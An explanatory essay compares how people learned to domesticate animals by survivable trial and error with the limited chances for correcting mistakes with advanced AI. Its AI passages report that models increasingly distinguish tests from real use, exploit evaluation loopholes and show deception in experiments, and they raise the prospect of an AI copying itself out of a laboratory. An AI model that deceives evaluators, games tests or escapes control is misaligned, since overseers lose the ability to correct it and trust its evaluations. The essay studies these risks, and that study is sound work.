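# Trial and error in domestication and with advanced AI: thousands of years of survivable mistakes against few chances

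## What trial and error needs in order to work

Trial and error is a way of learning in which people attempt something, see what went wrong and change the next attempt. People learned to live with cattle, dogs and other animals largely in this way over thousands of years, and some died in the process. A farmer who misjudges a bull can die, but his neighbours build a stronger pen and his village goes on breeding cattle. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that misjudging a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, would leave nobody to try again. Others reply that AI developers also make plenty of small mistakes, and can learn from those before they face a large one.

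### Terms from animal breeding and from AI

Domestication is hereditary change, over generations, that makes an animal population fit to live with people and serve their uses. Taming gets one animal used to people, with no hereditary change. A hand-reared wolf may be tame, but its cubs will start life as wary as any other wolf's. *The Australian dingo* repeats an example from the geographer Jared Diamond: Hannibal's war elephants were tamed wild animals, and so are the elephants that work in Asia today, because people never bred a separate captive population.

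Scholars disagree about where domestication begins and ends. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, reviewed dozens of published definitions, identified nine recurring conditions, and kept two: the change must be heritable, and it must happen in a population. Mice living in the walls of a house can qualify under that definition. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects to a different proposal, which he complains would count bed bugs as domesticated but not racehorses. A definition that includes human use is more helpful for a comparison with AI, because people acquire AI systems deliberately.

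Selection produces the hereditary change. The animals that people keep leave young and the ones they kill or drive off do not, so each generation takes after the animals that people kept from the last. Breeders may select on purpose, but Darwin, whom Spengler and colleagues quote, saw that selection also happens when people preserve their most valued animals and destroy the rest "without a thought for altering the breed". He called this unconscious selection. A family that eats the goat that butts the children and keeps the quiet one is selecting for quiet goats, even if it doesn't intend to. Trial and error can therefore succeed with animals even when people don't know they are running a trial.

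Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, including when it could do otherwise. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish alignment from control. A system with the wrong aims may still stay under control if its safeguards are good enough, much as a sound fence can contain a bad-tempered bull.

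"Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose systems, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as able to perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Superintelligence would be more advanced still, and nobody has built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argued in a 2025 book that people must not build it with anything like today's methods. They regard loss of control as the default outcome, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

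### Five conditions

Trial and error depends on five conditions: many tries, errors that people notice, errors that they survive, tries that resemble the next case, and time to correct between tries. If any one is missing, learning breaks down. A cook working on a new soup has all five. She makes it every week, she tastes it, the worst that can happen is a ruined pot, next week's soup will be the same soup, and she has days to decide what to change.

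Trial and error needs repeated tries. Suppose an amateur bakes a wedding cake for his sister and it sinks in the middle. He can see that it sank, it harmed nobody, another cake of the kind would behave the same way, and he has months to work out what happened. But his sister marries only once, so he has no second cake on which to use what he learned. With a single try, he also can't tell a bad recipe from a one-time problem with the oven. Even many tries can miss a rare fault. If a recipe goes wrong in one batch out of a hundred, the chance of fifty good batches in a row is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so most cooks who had made fifty batches would think the recipe sound. Missing a rare fault is a nuisance with cakes, but it is a serious problem when the fault is dangerous.

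A host whose guests are too polite to mention the salt can oversalt hundreds of dinners over twenty years and learn nothing, because he never hears about the mistake. The time between a failure and its discovery by those responsible is the detection lag, and here it lasts until someone tells him. AI developers have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. But when Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies, covering systems available up to mid-2025, they found that the evidence was slightly against models having situational awareness, which is roughly a grasp of what they are and what circumstances they are in. This grade also changed more than any other when they scored the studies more strictly or more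 generously, and some of the studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Neither finding is a good reason to assume that a model that passes its tests is free of dangerous capabilities.

Gathering wild mushrooms shows what happens when only survival is missing. The wood is full of mushrooms, next year's crop will look like this year's, and there is a whole winter in between for study. The forager who eats a death cap will also find out that he made a mistake. He just cannot use the knowledge. An unrecoverable error is a mistake after which the people who made it cannot try again, and a critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. (The argument that AI allows only one such attempt goes by the phrase "first critical try".)

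The cook's practice at making stew for four people doesn't fully prepare her to make it for four hundred. The small pot heated through within the hour, but the middle of the large one stays lukewarm, and when she leaves it overnight, the stew cools so slowly that it spoils. Transfer is the extent to which lessons from harmless cases hold in dangerous ones, and engineers often have to act without knowing how much of it they will get. In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler gives the example of a spacecraft sent to Mars. Its builders can only approximate Martian conditions before it enters the atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its builders had not anticipated.

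Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, connects the example to Yudkowsky and Soares's central argument, which is about a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

Researchers can partly check how well laboratory results carry over to the outside world, and the results so far are poor. Uuk and colleagues rated each of their 19 studies on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment, and none received the top mark. They add that studies of the most dangerous properties may be unable to earn that mark if they are done responsibly. Two of the conditions for trial and error therefore conflict, because the safer researchers make a test, the less it resembles the case they are worried about. A cattle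 breeder can test a real bull in a real field because the worst outcome is his own death.

Trial and error works only if the interval between tries is longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake, find its cause and fix it. This requirement is easiest to overlook in a busy restaurant. Suppose the frying oil has gone off. The first customer complains at once, nobody falls ill, every plate is the same dish, and there will be hundreds more that night, but forty more plates go out before the complaint reaches the kitchen. A week's delay would ruin a restaurant but make no difference to a cattle breeder, whose next calf is most of a year away.

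Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so officials who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and officials who wait may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues report that, over about a year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete went from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Uuk and colleagues ran into the same problem, because the systems in their 19 studies were already a generation behind the newest ones by the time they published.

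### Speed and finality

People who contrast AI with domestication tend to combine two claims that can be true independently. The first is that AI develops over years, while domestication took millennia, and the second is that a mistake with AI could be final. Speed affects how much time there is to correct a mistake before the next try, while finality means that nobody is left to correct it.

A mistake can spread quickly and still be recoverable. A faulty update to a phone app can reach millions of people in an hour, and a repaired version can follow the next day. Some people expect AI failures to be more serious but also recoverable. Adler quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophic AI risk, who agrees "100 percent" that at some point an AI system is likely to copy itself out of a laboratory, spread across the internet and do significant damage. Lee doubts that the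 damage could amount to extinction.

Other things happen slowly but can't be undone. Hunters and herders took many centuries to wipe out the aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, and later care did not bring it back. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also concerns a change that could be slow but final, though their urgency makes this easy to overlook. According to Adler, they make no claim about when superintelligence will arrive, and they would like humanity to build it eventually, once people know how to direct its goals. Even if it took a century, the gap between before and after would remain.

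The two claims affect each other. More time allows more tries on the safe side of the gap, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares think people have a better chance if they go slowly. Speed can also turn a recoverable error into a final one. A cook can put out a burning pan with a lid if she acts at once, but if she waits ten minutes she will have lost the kitchen. Whether people can recover from an AI failure may likewise depend on whether it spreads faster than they can respond. If so, the delay in detecting the failure matters as much as the size of the original mistake.

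The claims about speed and finality need different evidence. If developers could show that they find and repair every failure between one release and the next, they would largely answer the worry about speed, but not the worry about finality, because their record would include only failures that people survived. A proof that no AI could ever do irreparable harm would settle the worry about finality, but lesser harms could still keep arriving faster than anyone can repair them.

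### Survivable for whom

An error can kill a farmer and leave his village alive, so calling an error survivable requires saying who survives it. Adler treats the pioneers of flight as a case of trial and error at the level of the individual. They jumped off hilltops, and some of them died, but others carried on until somebody had an aeroplane that a pilot could control. A death teaches something only if another person learns how it happened and is willing to try again. If a forager dies alone in the wood after eating a poisonous mushroom and nobody finds him, the village learns nothing about mushrooms.

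A community or an organisation can also fail while others continue. If a village loses its whole herd, the people in the next valley still have theirs. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander cost more than a hundred million dollars and put many careers at risk, but as Adler points out, a space agency can try again with a few years' work and some hundreds of millions more.

If a mistake kills everyone, no other community is left to learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot manage risks of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares count superintelligence among them. Adler does not share their confidence, but holds that even a one or two percent chance of everyone's death would be an outlandish risk to tolerate if people could do anything about it.

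An error can be unrecoverable without killing everyone. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme by Charlotte Stix and her co-authors that grades losses of control over AI by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A "deviation" is low on both, a "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, and a "strict" one is both severe and persistent. Persistence determines whether people can try again. A bounded loss might kill a great many people and still leave the survivors able to learn from it and make another attempt, while after a strict loss large numbers of people might be alive with no way to regain control.

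The evidence that such a loss could happen is weak so far. Uuk and colleagues rate it "weakly plausible", which grades the strength of the evidence, not the odds of a loss. The grade is low mainly because the experiments were artificial and narrow. Most of them did find signs of the behaviour they tested for, such as deception, but in settings far from ordinary use.

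## Early domestication: how many attempts and how many generations

Domestication is the usual example of people learning from a very large number of tries. Researchers can now estimate roughly how long it has gone on, but they know much less about how often people tried to domesticate an animal and gave up.

### Dates for five animals

People domesticated dogs first, thousands of years before farming. Earlier estimates of when dogs originated ranged from 135,000 to 15,000 years ago. Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, attribute this range to imprecise genetic dating and the similarity of early dog and wolf bones. Using DNA from old remains, they identified a dog about 15,800 years old at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye and one about 14,300 years old at Gough's Cave in England. Until then, the oldest dog with a clear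 genetic identification was about 10,900 years old. Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, added one about 14,200 years old from Kesslerloch in Switzerland. It was already genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, so dogs had begun to split into regional populations well before then. The age of the Pınarbaşı dog is therefore only a minimum for how long dogs have existed. Nobody knows which people first kept dogs, or where.

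People were managing goats in Southwest Asia probably before 8200 BCE, according to *Inferring Domestic Goat Demographic History Through Ancient Genome Imputation*. *Ancient genomics and the origin, dispersal, and development of domestic sheep* (Daly, Mullin and colleagues, 2025) traces sheep management to the middle of the ninth millennium BCE in the north of the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to the mountains of western Iran. Domestication goes beyond management because it requires hereditary change. The herders at Aşıklı Höyük in central Türkiye (about 8300 to 7500 BCE) kept sheep inside the settlement and culled young males, but their animals had not yet shrunk or changed shape as later domestic sheep did. Genetic change can also come before changes in the bones. At Ganj Dareh in western Iran, around 8000 BCE, goats still looked wild but already differed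 genetically from wild goats, according to *Herded and hunted goat genomes from the dawn of domestication*.

Cattle have two origins. *The Genomic Landscape of Cattle* (Liu, Dao and colleagues, 2026) dates the humpless cattle of the Near East to about 10,500 years ago and the humped zebu of the Indus Valley to more than 8,000 years ago. Both descend from the aurochs, but from populations that had separated at least 200,000 years earlier.

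Researchers disagree about when horses were domesticated. Librado, Tressières and colleagues (2024), in *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia*, analysed 475 ancient horse genomes and concluded that people took control of the breeding of modern horses' ancestors around 2200 BCE. Before that, the number of breeding animals fell sharply, starting no earlier than about 2700 BCE. Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, reply that this genetic shift alone does not define domestication. They argue that people managed, milked and rode horses from several separate populations long before 2200 BCE. Part of their evidence comes from the Yamnaya, steppe herders who lived from about 3200 to 2600 BCE. Some Yamnaya skeletons have the kind of damage that habitual riding causes, and two individuals had traces of horse milk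 in their dental plaque.

Part of this disagreement is about what "domestication" means. If it means hereditary change, it probably began before 2200 BCE, because the modelling that Anthony and colleagues cite puts the start of selection on a gene region linked to fear at around 3000 BCE. If it means full control over breeding, Librado and colleagues' date is better.

### Counting the generations

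The number of generations is the number of years divided by the average age at which the animals have young. Of these five animals, only the horse has a measured figure here. Librado and colleagues calculated an average of about 7.4 years over the last 15,000 years, using the mutations and reshuffling of DNA that had built up in genomes of known age. The other generation lengths in the table are assumed round numbers.

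| Animal | Starting point | Years since then | Years per generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Oldest confirmed dog | 15,800 | 3 (assumed) | about 5,300 |
| Sheep | Management, about 8500 BCE | 10,500 | 3 (assumed) | about 3,500 |
| Goats | Management, by 8200 BCE | 10,200 | 3 (assumed) | about 3,400 |
| Cattle (humpless) | Near East | 10,500 | 5 (assumed) | about 2,100 |
| Horses | Controlled breeding, about 2200 BCE | 4,200 | 7.4 (measured) | about 570 |

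These are rough numbers. If dogs bred at two years on average, the total rises to 7,900, and at four years it falls to about 3,950. The horse count is probably too low, because breeders cut the interval between generations to about 3.5 years around 2200 BCE and to about 4.1 years in the last two centuries. Librado and colleagues think the early pressure for fast breeding eased after about 1000 BCE. If the short interval lasted until then, horses have had roughly 770 generations. Counting from 3500 BCE, when the people of Botai in Kazakhstan may have kept horses, would add nearly 200 more at the average interval.

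A total like 5,300 generations measures how long dogs have lived with people, but the important changes may have needed far fewer. Daly and colleagues note that smaller, visibly domestic sheep had spread well beyond the range of wild sheep about a thousand years after management began. At three years a generation, that is about 330 generations, less than a tenth of the total.

Each generation also gave people many tries, because it contained many thousands of animals in many different yards, and every encounter with one of them could go well or badly. The number of animal generations limited how fast the animals could change, while people passed on what they knew about them from parent to child, over human generations. If a human generation is 25 years, cattle-keeping has lasted about 420 of them. A herder who kept cattle for thirty years would have seen six generations of cattle, enough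 to suspect that a vicious cow tends to have vicious calves.

### Routes into domestication

Archaeologists often use Melinda Zeder's scheme to sort the ways animals came to live with people. Some animals were drawn to human settlements, some went from prey to livestock, and people captured others on purpose.

Dogs probably descend from wolves that were drawn to human settlements. Wolves that scavenged near a camp without bolting would have got more food, and people would have tolerated the ones that didn't threaten them. After many litters, the wolves around camps would have been less wary than other wolves. This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Marsh and colleagues compared chemical traces of diet in bones from Gough's Cave and found that dogs and humans had eaten at a similar level of the food chain, but so had a wolf found there. At Pınarbaşı, the bones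 of newborn dogs, which reflect their mothers' diet, suggest that the mothers ate some fish. Small freshwater fish are common in the layers where people lived, so people were probably feeding the dogs or leaving scraps for them. Those animals were already dogs, though, so their diet is weak evidence about how wolves first came near camps.

Goats and sheep are the standard examples of hunters turning into herders. Librado and colleagues' reconstruction of Botai suggests how this can happen gradually. The local horse population began growing some eighty horse generations before the settlement and increased about 2.4-fold, perhaps because a wetter climate suited the horses. People settled there and lived almost entirely on horses. Over the last twenty horse generations of the site (140 to 240 years), the horse population declined. Librado and colleagues think the people may have responded by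 penning horses and breeding them younger to protect their shrinking food supply. Each of these steps was small enough to undo. For example, a hunter who spared the mares one year could go back to killing them the next.

Cattle are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues group them with the animals that hunters came to herd, but their domestication seems to have begun with deliberate and risky capture. According to *The genomic natural history of the aurochs* (2024), domestication involved taking a small number of animals from the Southwest Asian population. Dan Bradley, the geneticist who led the study, connects the small number to the animal's temper. SciTechDaily quotes him as saying that the wild ox "must have been a highly dangerous beast", which hints that people first captured and tamed only a very few. The people who bred horses around 2200 BCE are a clearer case of deliberate effort,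 since they bred close relatives together to meet an already strong demand for fast transport.

### Why "calibrated" is the wrong word for most of this

The people who first lived with wolves drove off the animal that snapped at a child and let the one that barked at strangers stay. Domesticating dogs or cattle over thousands of years was not calibration, which requires a target, a way to measure the error, and a known way to correct it. A shopkeeper has all three when she puts a one-kilogram weight on her scales and adjusts the dial until it reads one kilogram. The people who first lived with wolves had none of them. They could not have been aiming for a dog, because nobody had ever seen one.

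Goats are the best-documented case. Their domestication in the Zagros mountains of Iran may have been unwitting, according to *Stable isotope analysis of human bone from Ganj Dareh, Iran*. The herders there killed most young males, presumably for meat, since a herd needs few of them. A handful of males would then have fathered most of the kids, even if the herders did not intend this. Goat genomes from Ganj Dareh fit this account. They contain long stretches in which both copies of the DNA are identical, which is a sign of inbreeding, and the DNA inherited through fathers differs in diversity from the DNA inherited through mothers.

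Some selection was less accidental. Daly and colleagues found signs that ancient herders selected sheep for coat pattern, horns and growth rate, all traits a herder can see. Even so, domestic animals did not move steadily away from the wild. After the first cattle left Southwest Asia, they mated widely with wild aurochs bulls. Herders breeding for calmness would have kept the wild bulls out, but early herders may not have been able to, or may have liked the larger calves. Dogs also mixed with their wild relatives. Marsh and colleagues found that a dog from Tel Hreiz in Israel, about 7,000 years old, got 13 to 19 percent of its ancestry from local wolves, depending on the method of estimation. By 2,300 years ago, dogs from Ashkelon, also in Israel, had less than 5 percent.

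Unconscious selection corrects only faults that someone notices and dislikes. Herders could easily pick out a goat that butted children, but they would not have traced a slow harm, such as a disease that passes from goats to the people who milk them, to the animal responsible.

### Many communities, separate mistakes

No one can count the attempts at domestication, but several species clearly had more than one. Cattle domestication had two separate starts. Goat herding may have emerged in several centres, according to *Early animal farming and zoonotic disease dynamics*, which dates it to about 8400 BCE on Cyprus, 8200 to 8000 BCE at Nevalı Çori on the upper Euphrates, and 7900 BCE at Ganj Dareh. Whether sheep were domesticated in one centre or several is still an open question, according to *Mouflon and Domestic Sheep Phylogeny*. Bergström and colleagues say the question is also open for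 dogs, which descend from at least two distinct wolf populations.

These communities were running different experiments at the same time. Around 8000 BCE, the people of Ganj Dareh herded goats but still hunted sheep, while the people of Aşıklı Höyük, more than a thousand kilometres to the west, kept sheep in pens. The distance between them kept each mistake local, so the loss of every sheep at Aşıklı Höyük would not have affected the goatherds of Ganj Dareh.

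Communities were also in contact, so they could replace animals they had lost. Marsh and colleagues found genetically similar dogs among three groups of hunter-gatherers who differed in both culture and ancestry. The people at Gough's Cave had no detectable ancestry from the group that most likely spread dogs across Europe, so they probably got their dogs by exchange, though Marsh and colleagues allow that dogs may have travelled through some other network. Much later, when drought struck the southern Levant about 4,200 years ago, humped cattle (zebu) from the east entered the herds and helped them survive. When rinderpest, a cattle plague, devastated African herds in the late nineteenth century, people brought in zebu to restock them.

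The rinderpest case also shows the limit of this protection, because the trade that lets a village replace its herd can also bring it the next plague. Errors stay local only while communities are separate enough, but farmers can benefit from their neighbours' mistakes only if they are near enough to hear of them. For most of the history of herding, people seem to have had enough separation and enough contact.

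### Lineages that ended

Many of the animals that people kept have no living descendants among domestic animals. The horses of Botai are the clearest example, though scholars disagree about whether they were domesticated. Horses made up 99 percent of the animals that people ate there. Anthony and colleagues argue for domestication, citing signs of corrals and milking as well as tooth wear. They compared horses that had worn bits with horses that had not, and found that a worn facet of three millimetres or more on a particular premolar was associated with bit use. Five of the 19 measurable Botai teeth had one. Taylor and Barrón-Ortiz (2021), in *Rethinking the evidence for early horse domestication at Botai*, compared the Botai teeth with those of Ice Age horses from North America, which nobody could have bridled, and argued against domestication.

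Librado and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on teeth. In 36 horses from Botai, they found that generations had shortened about as much as they later did under the breeders of 2200 BCE. They saw no such change in the earlier horses they studied. This is hard to explain without some human control over breeding, but they found no close-kin mating, so the control may have been fairly loose.

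Today's domestic horses came from the western steppes, probably around the lower Volga and Don rivers, rather than from the Botai herds. From about 2000 BCE they replaced almost every other horse population in Eurasia, according to *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*. Anthony and colleagues regard Przewalski's horse, the stocky, wild-looking horse of Mongolia, as a feral descendant of the Botai herds. They suspect that people in central Europe had also domesticated a local population before 3100 BCE, which has left almost no ancestry in modern horses. The dogs that lived in the Americas before Europeans arrived also mostly disappeared after 1492.

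The Ice Age "dogs" may never have been dogs. Archaeologists had used the shape of their bones to identify early dogs at Goyet in Belgium (about 34,000 years old), Razboinichya Cave in Siberia (33,000), Předmostí in Czechia (28,500) and Eliseevichi in Russia (17,600). Marsh and colleagues report that the DNA of these animals places them in wolf populations that are now extinct. Bergström and colleagues found that another animal from Goyet, about 13,700 years old, was also a wolf, although its small size, red stains and marks of human handling had suggested it might be a dog.

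Bergström and colleagues also caution that their test would miss a separate domestication that died out. The test measures how much ancestry an animal shares with a living dog, in this case the Basenji, an African breed. An animal from such a domestication would share no more ancestry with a Basenji than a wild wolf does, so it would count as a wolf. People may have tamed the Goyet animal, or even bred a line of such animals for centuries, without the test detecting it. This matters more for counting attempts than for dating dogs, since the number of failed attempts with wolves could be zero or a hundred.

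### The species that nobody domesticated

Francis Galton, the Victorian polymath, thought that many attempts at domestication had failed. In *The First Steps towards the Domestication of Animals* (1865) he collected travellers' reports of peoples around the world who kept wild animals as pets, and concluded that "every wild animal has had its chance". To be domesticated, he argued, an animal had to be hardy, fond of people, attached to comfort, useful, easy to tend and willing to breed in captivity. He thought that the animals that met these conditions had been domesticated long ago, and that the rest would stay wild for as long as they existed.

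In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of wild land mammals that eat plants, or plants and meat, and weigh more than about 45 kilograms. People domesticated fourteen of them. Thirteen came from Eurasia, which had 72 candidates, and none came from Africa south of the Sahara, which had 51. Diamond thinks the difference lies in the animals rather than the peoples, and notes that African herders readily took up Eurasian cattle and sheep once they could get them. He argues that a single obstacle is enough to rule a species out, such as a diet that is hard to supply, slow growth, refusal to breed in captivity, bad temper, a tendency to panic or the lack of a herd hierarchy that a human can take over.

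Zebras are Diamond's best-known example. They look like horses and live where diseases kill horses, so Europeans in Africa had good reason to want them. Some people in nineteenth-century South Africa hitched zebras to carts, and the zoologist Walter Rothschild drove a carriage pulled by a team of them through London. Diamond reports that zebras become dangerous as they get older, bite without letting go, and injure more American zookeepers each year than tigers do. They are also very hard to lasso, because they watch the rope and duck.

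These stories show that people could tame some zebras for some purposes. They are poor evidence about domestication, since Rothschild did not breed his team for calmness over many generations. If zebras reproduce at about the pace of horses, even an unbroken fifty-year programme would have covered only seven generations, while horses have had 570 or more under domestication. Soviet breeders got results with foxes through deliberate selection within a few decades, but foxes have young at one year old. Diamond may well be right that zebras are unusually bad candidates, but these attempts establish only that zebras were not worth the trouble to Europeans in Africa, who had mules and later motor vehicles.

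The aurochs is an awkward case for Galton's view. It was large and dangerous, and Diamond's "bad temper" seems to apply to it as much as to the zebra. Hunters in Europe lived alongside it for thousands of years, and the genetic evidence suggests they did not domesticate it. Liu and colleagues note that the maternal lineage typical of northern European aurochs is almost absent from modern cattle, because Europe's cattle came from the Near East. By nine thousand years ago, a few people in Southwest Asia had already managed to capture a few aurochs, though a visitor to Europe at that time could have wrongly concluded that the species had had its chance and was destined to stay wild.

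### Judging the method by its successes

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a method only by the cases that succeeded. For example, someone who asks only restaurants that have been open for fifty years how risky the business is will probably underestimate the risk. It is easy to make the same mistake about domestication, because the successes are the crops and animals we still see on farms.

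It is hard to say how often trial and error yields a useful animal. Fourteen of Diamond's 148 candidates were domesticated, a success rate of a little over 9 percent, but that assumes people seriously tried every candidate. If they seriously tried only thirty, the rate is nearly half. Nobody knows how many they tried, and the Goyet wolf shows why it is so hard to find out. The success rate within a species is also uncertain. If Anthony and colleagues are right, people managed horses from three populations, and one of them supplied almost all the horses alive today. People who look at a Labrador and imagine long, steady improvement do so partly because they don't see the animals that left few or no descendants.

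The bias matters less for a second question, which is how much harm the failures did. The failures we know about were survivable. When the western steppe horses spread, other peoples' horses vanished but horse-keeping continued, and the men who gave up on zebras went back to mules. Worse failures may have left little trace, such as a village that depended on one herd and starved. But even with an incomplete record, there is reason to think such a disaster would have stopped at the village, because a bull can kill only the people within its reach. This reasoning is much less reassuring about disease, which can spread from one village to others.

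Better methods could reveal some of the failed attempts missing from the record. Librado and colleagues can estimate the pace of breeding from a single dated genome, and they suggest using this to find early husbandry that left no mark on the skeleton. So far they have applied it to horses. If someone tried it on ancient gazelle or deer bones and found that generations had suddenly shortened near a settlement, that would be good evidence that people had managed a herd for a while and then abandoned it.

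## Dangerous bulls, biting dogs and animal diseases: which failures taught people something

Herders learned from dangerous animals long before anyone wrote the lessons down. Some of the oldest surviving written rules come from Mesopotamia, where lawmakers of about the eighteenth century BCE set out what an owner owed after his ox killed someone. They treated an ox's earlier attacks as a warning and made the owner pay if he ignored it.

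### The ox that had gored before

Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris, fell to Hammurabi of Babylon in the fourth decade of his reign, according to *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966). Its laws cover an ox known to gore. If the authorities of the ward, or city neighbourhood, have told the owner about the ox and he fails to guard it, he pays two-thirds of a mina of silver (40 shekels) if it kills a man and 15 shekels if it kills a slave. The same laws set a hired man's wage at one shekel a month plus barley, so 40 shekels was more than three years' pay in silver. The payment for severing another man's finger was also 40 shekels, and for biting off his nose it was 60, so the lawmakers evidently did not regard the owner as a killer.

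*How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* (Wright, 2019) translates the laws on goring oxen issued by Hammurabi, who reigned from 1792 to 1750 BCE. If an ox gores a man to death in the street, his family has no claim. Once an ox has become a habitual gorer, the district informs its owner, who must then file down its horns (other translators think he must cover them) and keep it under control. If he does not, and the ox kills someone, he owes 30 shekels for a free man and 20 for a slave. An uncompensated first death can therefore lead to the warning that makes the owner liable for the next one.

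Exodus 21:28–32 follows the same order with harsher penalties. If an ox kills a person, people must stone it and may not eat its meat, but the owner goes free. If the ox was known to gore and the owner had been warned but did not keep it in, he must die as well, unless he pays a ransom for his life. A child's death counts the same as an adult's. If the victim is a slave, the ox's owner pays the slave's master 30 shekels and loses the ox. Since people had to stone an ox after its first killing, the warning must have come from an earlier attack that killed no one, or from an attack on other animals. Stoning a bull also kept it from fathering more like itself, although Exodus does not give this as a reason.

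Under the laws of both Eshnunna and Exodus, when one ox killed another, the two owners split the price of the live ox and the carcass of the dead one. Suppose each ox was worth 20 shekels and the carcass 4. Each owner ends up with 12 shekels, a loss of 8. Exodus adds that if the ox was already known to gore, its owner must replace the dead ox in full and may keep the carcass. He then loses 16 shekels instead of 8, and his neighbour loses nothing.

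Eshnunna's lawmakers used the same formula for a vicious dog, again with a payment of 40 shekels, and for a wall that threatened to fall. If the ward had warned the wall's owner and he did not strengthen it, he could be put to death, and the king decided the case. Hammurabi was also harsher about buildings than about oxen. St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox* lists death as the builder's penalty in the matching case. Perhaps lawmakers were more lenient about oxen because an ox can surprise a careful owner, while a wall falls for reasons he could have found.

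Most scholars think the Babylonian and biblical goring rules share a distant legal tradition, but Wright argues that the biblical writer worked directly from Hammurabi's text, probably between 740 and 640 BCE, when scribes still trained by copying it. On either account, the distinction between an unexpected goring and a foreseeable one lasted about a thousand years. We know less about how often judges applied it, because a training text is good evidence of what scribes thought fair but weaker evidence of what happened after an actual goring.

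An owner may not hear that his ox has hurt someone on the far side of the village, or may prefer not to know. The lawmakers made the ward responsible for telling him, so he found out sooner and could no longer claim ignorance.

### The "one bite" rule

England also had rules for repeat offenders. The ninth-century code of King Alfred, which opens with a translation of laws from Exodus, required a dog's owner to pay six shillings for its first bite, twelve for the second if he had kept feeding the dog, and thirty for the third.

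Later judges were easier on owners. In *Buxendin v Sharp* (1696), a man sued over a bull that had a habit of running at people, and he lost because he had not alleged that its owner knew about the habit. Lawyers call this requirement *scienter*. It did not protect owners of lions and other wild animals, because judges presumed that everyone knows a lion is dangerous.

Under what people often call the "one bite" rule, an owner is liable for a bite if he already knew that his dog was dangerous. The name is misleading because he could have learned this without an earlier bite, for example by seeing the dog lunge at the postman, and he would then be liable for its first bite.

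The rule works badly when a kind of animal is dangerous but the individual has no record of harm. In *Bard v Jahnke* (2006), a bull named Fred, loose among the cows, badly injured a carpenter working in a New York dairy barn. Fred had never threatened anyone. The carpenter's expert said that breeding bulls are dangerous in general, but New York's highest court ruled for the farmer because he had no reason to think that Fred was. In 2025 the same court changed its position in *Flanders v Goodfellow*, a case about a dog that bit a postal worker, and allowed victims to sue for ordinary carelessness.

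Other laws have made owners liable even without a prior warning. *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* quotes a Roman rule against keeping a dog in a way that might let it hurt someone where people commonly pass. If a free person died, the owner owed 200 solidi (gold coins), whatever the dog had done before. Many American states now make owners liable for a first bite. Such a rule gives owners a reason to put up a fence before anything goes wrong, but lawmakers could write it only because dogs had already bitten people.

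### The gentle calf

Under the goring-ox rules, people judged an animal by its past behaviour. That fails with a bull calf reared alone. The calf follows its feeder and lets children scratch its head, and for up to two years nothing goes wrong. Once it matures, it may attack the people who raised it. *Cattle Safety*, from the National Ag Safety Database, tells of a Kansas breeder who walked up to his three-year-old herd bull to read its tattooed number. The bull had been a family pet as a calf and had never been aggressive, and the breeder learned "the hard way" how dangerous such a bull can be. Some writers fear that AI systems could likewise pass their tests while weak and become dangerous as they grow stronger.

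Bull calves that people raise by bottle can become dangerous when they mature, according to Joe Stookey, an animal behaviour specialist at the University of Saskatchewan, in The Western Producer's *Babying calves may turn deadly* (2006). Young animals learn early in life which species they belong to, a process called imprinting, and a bottle-raised calf comes to treat people as its own kind. When a bull calf reaches sexual maturity, it competes with people for rank by pushing them, as it would other bulls. Stookey does not regard this as viciousness, but a person cannot survive much pushing from an animal that weighs close to a tonne. He says the same happens with male sheep, llamas and deer, but not with females or castrated males. He found 15 human deaths from deer over five years in the United States, and thinks bottle-raised males were probably responsible.

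Farmers had long thought dairy bulls more dangerous than beef bulls. *Human–Animal Interactions with Bos taurus Cattle and Their Impacts on On-Farm Safety*, a systematic review, found that most reported bull attacks came from dairy breeds, although few studies recorded the breed. Dairy bulls might be more aggressive by nature or because of how they are raised. Dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers within days and feed them from buckets, while beef calves stay with their mothers.

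Edward Price and S. J. R. Wallach tested the effect of upbringing in *Physical isolation of hand-reared Hereford bulls increases their aggressiveness toward humans* (1990). Herefords are a beef breed with a reputation for calmness. Price and Wallach took Hereford calves from their mothers at one to three days old and raised them by hand, some in individual pens and others in groups. As the bulls grew up, 75 percent of those raised alone threatened their handlers, compared with 11 percent of those raised in groups. The researchers reported that only one of the more than 1,000 mother-raised bulls they had handled had ever attacked.

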